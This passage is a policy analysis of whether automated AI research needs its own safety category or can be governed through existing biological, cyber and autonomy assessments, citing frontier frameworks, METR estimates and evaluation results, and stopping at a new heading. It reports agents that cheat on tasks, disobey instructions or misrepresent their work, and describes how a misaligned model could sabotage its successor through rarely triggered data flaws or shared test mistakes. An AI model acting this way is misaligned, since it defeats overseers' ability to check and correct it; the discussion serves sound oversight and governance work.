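# Managing Automated AI Research Through Existing Risk Assessments and Capability Thresholds

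## The claim and the terms it uses

Automated AI R&D is the use of AI systems to do some or all of AI research and engineering. This work includes deciding what to study, writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. At frontier companies, which build the most capable models, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) now do a growing share of it, and their output goes into the next generation of models. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the end point as recursive self-improvement, in which models design and build more capable successors with little human intervention.

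People disagree about whether automated AI research needs its own rules. According to the downstream approach, it doesn't, because faster research matters only in that it may produce dangerous systems, and developers already test their systems for danger. If those tests are good and reach the right models in time, a separate risk category for "automated AI R&D" would be redundant.

### Terms

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US think tank Institute for Progress, applies the phrase "automated AI R&D" to any use of AI that speeds up AI research. It reserves "fully automated AI R&D" for AI systems running the entire process. A researcher who has an agent debug a training script is therefore already automating a small part of AI R&D.

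A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on severe risks. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. In its framework, a company lists the kinds of severe harm it tests for, called risk domains. Biological weapons and cyberattack are two common ones. Another is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it.

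The developer uses a domain assessment to decide whether a model is dangerous in one of these domains. The assessment combines tests with a judgement about what the results mean. A biological assessment might include questions about why a virology laboratory procedure has failed and how to fix it. Today's models answer such questions significantly better than human virologists, according to Fist and colleagues. An autonomy assessment, which is relevant to loss of control, measures what a model can do on long tasks without help.

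A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer must add safeguards or review the model further. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, gives an example. On 7 August the company had preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have "critical" cyber capabilities under the Preparedness Framework. It then confined work on Astra to research environments with higher security. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the training workloads OpenAI analysed. Researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, so total use hardly changed.

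Compute thresholds are based on how much calculation was used to train a model, rather than on what the model can do. A rule that applies above 10^26 training operations would cover a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations but not one trained with 9 × 10^25, even if the second were more dangerous. Compute thresholds are attractive because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts.

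Two other kinds of trigger concern research automation more directly. A research-automation threshold is a capability threshold for the ability to automate or accelerate AI R&D. A rate threshold depends on how fast AI capability is improving, regardless of any one model's level. Cotra (2026) recounts in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has written a trigger of this kind into its Responsible Scaling Policy.

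Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. For example, an Anthropic engineer who gives a coding task to an unreleased Claude model is using an internally deployed system. As Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, companies use the relevant systems internally first, so research automation depends heavily on this practice. A new model can therefore speed up research on its successor before anyone outside the company has access to it.

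### How far automation had gone by late 2026

OpenAI estimates how often its agents finish research tasks without human help, and groups the tasks by how long a person would need for them. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the company's November figures. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may explain only part of the rise.

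Success also depends on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, the agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Even so, the median researcher answering a hypothetical survey question would have given up 30 percent of the team's computing power, or 40 percent of its staff, to keep the agents.

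By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, and a long run may yield nothing useful, so Kahn's article overstates the figure when it describes it as three days of research output for each human day. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at the company still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and very little of the text the agents produce is high-level planning. In the first part of 2026, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed a human to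 intervene at least once.

Chan and colleagues report a similar change at Anthropic. AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. They completed 1 percent of R&D work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26 percent in August. Chan and colleagues add that people still have to step in because the systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work.

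Agents could do much of the work without making AI progress much faster, if the remaining human tasks or the supply of computing power limited the overall pace. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 investigating whether progress had actually accelerated. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed around 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. The main public measurement is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for general AI capability that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks.

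The estimate is imprecise. Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the acceleration ranged from 1.1 times, or almost none, to 2.9 times, and it fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. According to Fist and colleagues, Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August. Automation had most likely begun to speed up progress in at least one company by the autumn, but nobody outside that company can tell by how much. METR's regular tests of public models are of limited help because, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,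 the abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure even as they improve rapidly.

Many of the people doing this work want a way to control its speed. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. An early version of the page listed 1,171 names, and the software developer Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. The signatories believe that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They add that competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to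 develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools are for use if slowing down ever becomes necessary. Fist and colleagues note that the statement gives no specific justification for its main claims and that "pacing" could mean many different policies. But the signatories clearly regard the automation of research as something to govern in its own right, while the downstream approach denies that it is.

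### The argument in five premises

The downstream approach is easier to examine as an explicit argument:

1. **Acceleration does harm only through the systems it produces.** A company that does a year's research in a month has injured nobody by working quickly. Injury comes later, when someone misuses one of the resulting models or loses control of it.
2. **The existing risk domains cover the dangerous abilities of those systems.** However a model came about, its power to do severe harm will appear as skill in biology, cyberattack, autonomous action or some other domain for which developers already test.
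3. **Compute thresholds or general capability thresholds bring the right systems under assessment.** Thorough testing is expensive, so a cheaper signal has to pick out the models that need it, and that signal must not miss dangerous ones.
4. **Assessment reaches those systems, including unreleased ones, early enough.** For a model that only the company's own staff use, this means testing before it can do serious damage from inside. It also means testing again before later improvements make the first result out of date.
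5. **The safeguards that a domain threshold triggers are the ones needed.** When a model crosses a cyber threshold, for instance, the developer may tighten security around it. Such measures must also be enough for whatever danger the model poses while it does AI research.

*Conclusion:* a separate category for automated AI R&D adds nothing.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. For example, a company might have an excellent test for cyberattack skills but run it only on models it is about to release. A dangerous model could then work inside the company for months without being tested, even if the list of risk domains is sound. But a false premise would not by itself prove that research automation needs its own category, since this company could fix the problem by running its cyber test earlier. The case for a separate category is strongest where no such fix would close the gap.

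### Why the view appeals, and who relies on it

The approach is attractive largely because it ties rules to harms that people can identify. A regulator can explain why a model that helps someone build a biological weapon needs safeguards. It is harder to explain what is wrong with a model that makes a training run cheaper, since the savings may go to a dangerous system, a medical one or better safety research. OpenAI defends its own programme by arguing that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. Fist and colleagues likewise want any policy to target only development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.

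The approach is also practical because developers have already built biological and cyber tests and procedures for acting on the results, while methods for measuring research automation are still new. OpenAI describes its indicators as preliminary and concedes that some of the easiest to collect, such as the amount of code its teams write, are hard to interpret. Chan and colleagues also warn that new powers over research carry a risk, since a government could use a badly designed mechanism to slow every company except one it favours.

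Few authors defend all five premises together. Laws, company policies and research papers much more commonly depend on one or two of them, often without stating them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, require companies to publish frameworks that cover internally deployed models. Neither requires any disclosure specific to automated R&D, according to Fist and colleagues. In effect, the legislators left research automation to the companies' general treatment of severe risk. OpenAI followed the same pattern when it restricted Astra during development because of evidence about the model's cyberattack skills.

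Fist and colleagues accept part of the argument. They count a risk of research automation as serious if it acutely threatens the public or the security of the country, for example through cyberattacks or biological attacks carried out with the help of AI. One of the two routes to harm they describe is that these dangers arrive sooner. The other is a loss of human oversight over the research, and Fist and colleagues also recommend thresholds for the research activities themselves.

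Bills before the US Congress divide in a similar way. Under the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, developers would send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The provisions Fist and colleagues describe have no separate heading for research automation. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, would address research automation separately by requiring companies to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially accelerate or automate AI research.

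## Whether faster AI research does harm only through the systems it produces

Amazon's 2025 Frontier Model Safety Framework comes close to the first premise of the downstream approach. Amazon gives one reason for concern about automated AI R&D, which is that it could speed up work on "models that pose enhanced CBRN, Offensive Cybersecurity, or other severe risks". CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Amazon adds that the same automation could also produce the capabilities needed to solve global problems sooner. On this reasoning, the speed of research is neutral in itself, and its effects depend on what the models can do.

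Amazon has nevertheless set a separate threshold for automated AI R&D, alongside its thresholds for CBRN weapons and offensive cyber operations. A model crosses it when it can do all the work of building and releasing frontier models without human researchers, provided those models "will pose severe risk". Read literally, this excludes a model that could run a whole research programme but would produce only harmless successors. Although Amazon lists the threshold separately, it still depends on the risks covered by the other domains.

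In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), who test Amazon's models, describe a wider danger from cycles in which each model improves the next with little human oversight. They warn that such a cycle, if misaligned (working towards goals the developers did not intend), could enable covert sabotage. This concern goes beyond the framework's rationale because weak oversight is a fact about how a company makes its models.

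Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, support the premise in one respect. They compare companies' thresholds for cyber risk, biological risk and automated AI R&D, but try to estimate the expected harm from a model only for the first two. They exclude automated AI R&D from these estimates because it has no particular route to harm and would instead worsen other risks, such as loss of control and the concentration of power. But they propose a trigger based on the rate of AI progress, which defenders of the downstream approach would reject.

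Fist and colleagues would direct much of the policy at how society uses AI and defends itself. If a research activity crossed a danger threshold, they would encourage companies to move staff and computing power out of it and into spreading existing AI capabilities more widely, or into making automated research safer, partly by strengthening society's defences. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop held in July 2025 by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It notes that some people regard the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. On this view, AI agents don't need a safety threshold, just as better compilers didn't.

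### When a capability arrives before the defence

Suppose AI developers need 24 months at today's pace of research to build a model with a dangerous capability, such as giving expert help with designing a virus. Other people need 18 months to put a defence in place, and both groups start now. The defence is ready six months before the model. If AI research goes twice as fast and the defence work does not, the model arrives after 12 months, six months before the defence. The model is the same in both cases and gets the same score on every test, but in the second case people are unprotected against it for six months.

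In this example, the defence would come too late if research sped up by more than a third. METR's estimates of the current speed-up at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, which is wide enough to include both outcomes. The defence would be almost four months early at the low end and almost ten months late at the high end. These figures only illustrate the problem, because METR measured progress on well-defined tasks, not virus design.

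Much depends on whether AI also speeds up the defence. Let *s* be the pace of AI research compared with today, and *f* the share of the defence work that speeds up by the same factor. The capability arrives after 24/*s* months, and the defence after 18 × (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*) months.

| Pace of AI research | No defence work speeds up | Half speeds up | All speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 6 months early | 6 months early | 6 months early |
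| Twice as fast | 6 months late | 1.5 months late | 3 months early |
| Four times as fast | 12 months late | 5.25 months late | 1.5 months early |

At double speed, the defence is ready in time only if at least two-thirds of the work on it speeds up. At higher speeds, the part of the work that does not speed up matters more.

The share differs between domains. In cybersecurity, Chan and colleagues expect that attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI systems, since the work is largely digital. Biology is less favourable to defenders. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and a US government programme of 30-day early access let defenders use new models to find and patch software flaws before attackers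 have the same abilities. Fist and colleagues think this kind of proactive patching would be much harder in biology.

Faster AI research can help defenders more than attackers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by a partly different team, gives the example of AI that predicts when and how malicious people might carry out attacks. If forecasting is easier to automate than weapons expertise, faster research would leave the world better defended at any given level of danger. The paper also gives a reason to expect the opposite. Automated researchers may make slower progress on safety than on capability because safety is harder to measure, especially if systems hide their misbehaviour. Many abilities are useful to both attackers and defenders, and the outcome then depends on whether defenders can use them first.

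The example also assumes that the defenders start early. If they start only once the capability exists, they need 18 months at either pace. Faster research then makes the exposed period begin sooner but not last longer, although further dangerous capabilities may arrive during it. Faster research does the most damage where people would otherwise have used the extra time to prepare.

A defender of the downstream approach can reply that an assessment need not stop at the model. It can also count the state of the defences. Anterola and colleagues show how this might work. For each type of attack, they calculate expected annual harm as

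*N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the harm from a success. They subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, and add up the differences across all types of attack. Patched software lowers *P*, and a stockpile of vaccine lowers *h*. Two identical models could therefore get different results if one arrived before the stockpile and the other after it.

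Some existing thresholds can take better defences into account. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold concerns additional expected harm at a severe scale, so better defences could keep a model below it. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, and a model could cross the lower one without crossing Google DeepMind's. Amazon's CBRN and cyber thresholds depend on how much help a model gives beyond public research and tools. An assessor applying them compares the model with what attackers already have, and learns little about what defenders have.

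For the reply to work, however, an assessor has to forecast when people will have the defence in use, which may be long after scientists have designed it. The assessor also has to forecast when attackers will have the capability, whether from this model, a stolen copy or a competitor's product, and how soon a stronger model will follow. That last forecast depends on the pace of AI research, so the biological assessment still has to account for the pace that the downstream approach was supposed to make irrelevant.

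Nobody can currently make these forecasts well. When Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biology, where the defence is likely to lag most, they found too little evidence to set any numerical threshold. They did produce numbers for cyber, but they describe the parameter values as their own illustrative starting points. Even their estimate of current annual damage from cybercrime, about $500 billion, has a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

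Even with an accurate forecast, the company would have limited options. It could hold a model back until the defence was ready, but this would help only until competitors caught up, which automation may help them do sooner. A 30-day head start for defenders would cover one of the six months in the example.

Institutions may adapt more slowly than any technical defence. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that AI could displace workers faster than they can retrain, and that officials in a hurry might impose overly broad or unenforceable restrictions. Fist and colleagues similarly worry about political backlash, such as broad bans on new data centres. Unemployment caused by AI still comes from the systems that companies deploy, so it is consistent with the first premise. But it counts against the second premise, that the existing risk domains cover the dangers, because a model can put people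 out of work without being able to help anyone build a weapon.

### When people understand less of how models are made

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) distinguishes the risks of rapid gains in capability from those of automating the research itself. Competition may push companies to hand most of their software research to agents. People would then oversee less of the work and find it harder to notice accidents, misuse or misalignment. A company could run into these problems even if its models improved no faster than before. Toner and colleagues also report the concern that full automation could make it harder for people to understand and control AI.

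Chan, Padarath and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and using that understanding to control it, for instance by reviewing what the agents produce. The "oversight gap" is the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much people achieve. Automation can increase the need for oversight because agents produce more code, experiments and decisions to review, and each decision matters more if it leads to a bigger jump in capability. It can also reduce the oversight people achieve, because a company may employ fewer researchers, and those who stay may lose the detailed knowledge of a codebase that lets them spot errors.

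Automation could also narrow the gap. Agents leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor the agents continuously, which human staff would not accept. Researchers who no longer write routine code have more time for checking, although they may spend it on new capabilities instead. Chan, Padarath and colleagues compare automation with high-level programming languages, which let people write more complicated software without reading the machine's instructions, and the software still behaves roughly as they intended. The comparison holds only if agents are about as dependable as a compiler, and today's agents are not. Chan and colleagues also note that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee.

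A defender of the downstream approach could respond that a flaw in the research process matters only if it shows up in a product, and developers can test products. A model can be safe even if the company that built it has a poor understanding of how it arrived at that model. Similarly, drug regulators approve some medicines based on trials even though nobody fully understands how those medicines work.

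A flaw can fail to show up for several reasons, the simplest being that it affects only rare situations. For example, an agent preparing training data might mislabel a small group of cases. The finished model would behave normally until a user's request resembled one of them. A researcher who had read the agent's changes would know to test for this, but if nobody had read them, testers would have to find the problem by chance among an enormous number of possible requests. A misaligned model trying to sabotage its successor could choose this kind of flaw deliberately.

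The tests may also come from the same process as the model. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI has stated that its agents help to train, evaluate and secure future models. If an agent misunderstands a safety requirement and then helps to write both the training code and the test, the model can pass because the test contains the same mistake.

Even independent evaluators need to know something about how the developer obtained its results, as METR's review of Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite shows. Amazon had run the model on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research tasks. In a task that involved repairing a damaged language model, it noticed that the names of two components differed, but copied the data across without checking that the dimensions matched, and failed. METR concluded from transcripts of such runs and scores on standard benchmarks that the model was below Amazon's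 threshold for automated AI R&D. METR's statement, which Krishna and colleagues print in full, shows that the evaluators also relied on information from Amazon to rule out severe under-elicitation, in which a test fails to bring out what a model can do. If Amazon's staff had not understood their own testing, they could not have supplied that information, and a low score would have been weaker evidence that the model lacked the capability.

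Lastly, a test can reveal a problem without helping anyone to fix it. Chan and colleagues worry that people will lose the expertise to fix problems as well as to detect them. A company that found a problem but lacked the expertise to fix it could withhold the model, which would prevent the immediate harm. It could also ask its AI agents for a repair that none of its staff could check, and run the test again.

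In these cases the harm still comes from a system's behaviour, so the causal part of the premise holds. But the cases undermine the inference that assessors can ignore how developers made the system, because what people know about that process determines where they look for faults and how far they can trust a good result. Fist and colleagues go further and allow that reduced oversight might create new risks as well as worsen familiar ones.

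### Power that no safety test measures

A company could also gain a dangerous amount of power from models that pass every biological and cyber test. Fist and colleagues describe a growing gap between the models a leading company uses internally and those available to the public. The company might use this advantage to gain economic dominance or an edge in cyber operations and persuasion. They call these risks speculative but point out that companies have abused such imbalances before. In the 17th century, the Dutch East India Company obtained a world monopoly on nutmeg by killing, enslaving or expelling most of the people of the Banda Islands.

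Chan and colleagues extend the argument to governments. They argue that checks on power are effective only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest. A state might use automated research to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

Replacing researchers may concentrate power more directly. A company that depends on thousands of people needs their cooperation, and they can object in public, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that if agents did the research, a handful of people could decide which dangerous capabilities to develop and deploy, with few checks from inside or outside the company. This danger comes from how the company organises its work, so testing the model would not reveal it.

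A defender of the downstream approach could reply that power has to be exercised through some capability. A company would need a model with strong cyber skills to take control of rivals' networks, or a persuasive model to manipulate politicians. Developers can test for both, and could add risk domains if the existing ones left out important abilities.

This answer works well for the most violent uses of power but less well for economic power, which may rest on ordinary abilities such as writing software, designing products or running a business. The danger would come from one company having abilities of this kind that nobody else could match, but no sensible threshold would treat a model as dangerous because it was good at accounting.

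Test scores also don't measure the gap in ability between actors, which is what power depends on. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, lagged the best closed ones by four months. Suppose a company has a four-month lead and its research then runs at twice the pace of everyone else's. After a year, it has made two years of progress at their pace, and its lead has grown to 16 months. Its model might have got the same scores if its competitors had kept up.

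Several things could limit the lead. Ideas and technology spread between companies, and gains in areas that favour defence could make relations between states more stable. AI systems might also become superhuman in a few fields long before they become superhuman in general, which would give other institutions time to respond. A large lead in AI research would therefore not necessarily bring a large advantage outside it, and there is no clear case yet of automated research producing such an advantage.

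Companies say little publicly about this risk. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, compared the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies with the judgements of 272 experts on AI risk. The experts placed the centralisation of power among the most severe risks for 2025 to 2030, but almost no company acknowledged it. The sample leaves out several developers of the most capable models because they were not publicly listed at the time, and a company may manage a risk without mentioning it. Anterola and colleagues' findings are a more direct indication, because power concentration is not among the three categories they found the main frontier companies tracking.

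Adding it would conflict with the other assessments. If a company withholds a model because the biological defences are not ready, the gap between its internal and public models grows. Releasing the model narrows the gap but gives attackers the capability. Fist and colleagues want AI capabilities to spread quickly and also want time to prepare defences. A company may have to choose between the two when a model has both economic and biological uses.

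Rivals might also respond to a lead they only expect. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive military advantage could lead other states to threaten or take pre-emptive action. People could then die in a conflict over an unfinished system. This harm fits the premise least well of any in the debate, since there would be no product to test.

### A narrower premise

Apart from such conflicts and hasty legislation, faster AI research harms people only through what AI systems do and what people do with them. But assessing a model's abilities alone is not enough, because faster research can also change how much harm a given model does. It can bring the model out before defences are ready, put it in the hands of one company that is well ahead of the rest, or leave its developers unable to judge their own test results.

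A developer could accept all of this without creating a separate category for automated AI R&D. Its biological and cyber assessments would then have to include forecasts of defences and the pace of research, and an explanation of how people had checked the agents' work. For power concentration, it would need to compare its internal models with those everyone else can use, which no assessment of a single model can do.

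## What biological, cyber and autonomy assessments would catch

The second premise of the downstream approach holds only if developers' lists of risk domains include every severe danger a new system could pose, and the tests in each domain are good enough to reveal it. The approach relies mainly on the domains of biology, cyberattack and autonomy, and developers' tests for these vary widely in quality.

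### Biological weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI both separate help for novices from help for experts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version in force since 8 July) sets its lower threshold at models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. The upper threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least roughly as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier.

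OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has similar levels. A model is "High" if it helps novices create known threats meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 did. It is "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process itself using laboratory equipment, without human involvement. Google DeepMind has a single level, based on how much extra harm people with low to medium resources would be expected to cause using the model.

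Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on the threshold's exact wording. Anthropic's upper threshold used to cover any model that could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams of experts. Anterola and colleagues recount that in April 2026 Anthropic conceded that many existing models already met a literal reading of this wording, but argued that such a reading missed the risk it had in mind. Anthropic has since rewritten the threshold to focus on whether a model can replace scarce experts. The new version is clearer, though assessors still have to judge when a model is as good as a leading specialist.

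The simplest tests measure knowledge, and some are now too easy to distinguish between the best models. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, these models score close to the maximum. On virology troubleshooting, the best models score about 52 percent, compared with about 22 percent for human experts. But making a weapon also takes materials and practical skill, so a high score does not show that a model would help anyone succeed.

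Uplift trials measure that help more directly, by comparing people who use the model with people who work without it. Anthropic ran such trials and scored the protocols that participants produced. Scores with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, were 1.82 times those without it. With Claude Opus 4.5, released six months later, they were 1.97 times as high, just short of the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and made more critical errors.

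These trials were small, and Anthropic published the ratios without confidence intervals. Anterola and colleagues point out that both the rise and the later fall could be noise. An assessor can therefore learn almost nothing from the gap between 1.97 and 2, because a repeat of the trial with the same model could easily have come out above 2.

Trials in a real laboratory are rarer. In 2025 the research group Active Site gave novices access to language models during laboratory work and found that the models did not improve their results. One possible explanation is that the work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire only by practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found another cause: the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. A reassuring result from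 2025 is therefore weak evidence about current models, and even weaker evidence about future ones.

No test settles whether a model has crossed the lower threshold, so both companies have treated models as having crossed it when they could not rule it out. Anthropic did so provisionally with Opus 4, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High while saying that it had no definitive evidence. This practice helps the downstream approach, because an unfamiliar model built by AI agents would get stronger safeguards whenever its testers were unsure.

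Anthropic has been less cautious about the upper threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model met the lower threshold but not the upper one. Anthropic released the version for general use with the same biological safeguards as the previous model.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, as High. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate tests for the High and Critical levels, and some of the newer ones measure much more than knowledge. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which the model predicts which hypotheses 21 unpublished experiments will support. In others, it devises new computational methods or carries out simulated laboratory work. OpenAI calls the prediction and computational methods tests exploratory.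 SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an independent assessment by a biosecurity organisation, found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct increase in biological capability.

Misuse by experts is already a practical concern. CBS News reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development (*Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). If the next model is much better at expert work, the upper threshold will matter more than the lower one, and developers have the least experience testing for it.

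### Cyberattack

OpenAI's High level for cyber covers models that remove existing limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws. A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI first applied safeguards for the High level to a general-purpose model in March 2026, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Six months later it rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical.

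The most informative public series of results comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It built a simulated corporate network and an attack on it that takes 32 steps. Each model starts from the same point of entry and has a fixed budget of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Anterola and colleagues collected the results:

| Model | Release | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full attacks completed |
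|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (with a tenth of the budget) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The institute first reported that Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a more recent evaluation found 6 of 10. With so few attempts, two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 56 percent, and six in ten with one from about 26 to 88 percent. The results show that both models can sometimes complete the attack, but not which is better at it.

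Test results also depend on the token budget. When the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 percent and had not levelled off. A model that fails every attempt might succeed with a larger budget, so a threshold that does not specify one can miss a dangerous model.

The two companies whose models succeeded responded differently. GPT-5.5's test results put it at OpenAI's High level, and OpenAI added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the same attack but triggered no requirements under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because Anthropic had dropped the policy's unfinished cyber category in February. Anthropic still chose to limit access to selected defenders, and it continues to publish cyber results.

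*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026) found that three other companies, Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, acknowledged cyber risk without setting a threshold for it. This is evidence against the second premise as a description of current practice. It is not an argument for a research-automation category, because these companies could add a cyber threshold instead.

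GPT-6 Astra's results show how much judgement a verdict requires even in this domain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark based on known browser flaws, but OpenAI suspected that it had learned about some of them in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then remembered a different one and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor.

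OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, with no guidance beyond the goal. It broke into the official release of the browser after 41 hours in total and gained control of the operating system within 12 hours. The outside testing firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for the previous model. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

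Someone therefore had to decide whether success against two products counted as "many hardened real-world critical systems", the phrase in OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes combining test results with expert assessments to conclude that the company could not rule out the Critical level. As in biology, OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation when it was uncertain.

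### Why cyber risk is easier to quantify

A tester can let a model carry out a complete attack on a simulated network, and software can check whether the attack succeeded. Nobody can safely do the same for a biological attack, so assessors test parts of the process and estimate the rest. If every stage is necessary, the probability of success is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ,

where each *p* is the probability of completing one stage after completing the earlier ones.

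Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has two stages. The attackers have a 50 percent chance of completing the planning and a 1 percent chance of then completing the physical work, for an overall chance of 0.5 percent. A model that guaranteed successful planning would only double the overall chance, to 1 percent, while one that raised the chance of completing the physical work to 10 percent would multiply it by ten, to 5 percent. Existing biological tests mostly measure planning and knowledge, where models are already strong, and provide much less evidence about the stages that limit an attacker.

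This has been reassuring because language models cannot do physical work. Anterola and colleagues think this reassurance is temporary, because automated laboratories and AI design tools are turning some practical obstacles into problems that software can solve.

Cyber assessors can also learn from real attacks. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI agent to extort 17 organisations within a month in early 2025. Later that year, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. Assessors can check their forecasts against cases like these, along with breach reports and records of software flaws. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that experts must estimate how often hypothetical attackers would succeed, and they have no record to check those estimates against.

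Cyber is the most favourable domain for the downstream approach because a test can reveal the dangerous ability itself. Cyber thresholds can still be poor, even though the risk is measurable. Jackson and colleagues criticise many of them for relying solely on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios, with little connection to evidence about actual harm.

### Three meanings of autonomy

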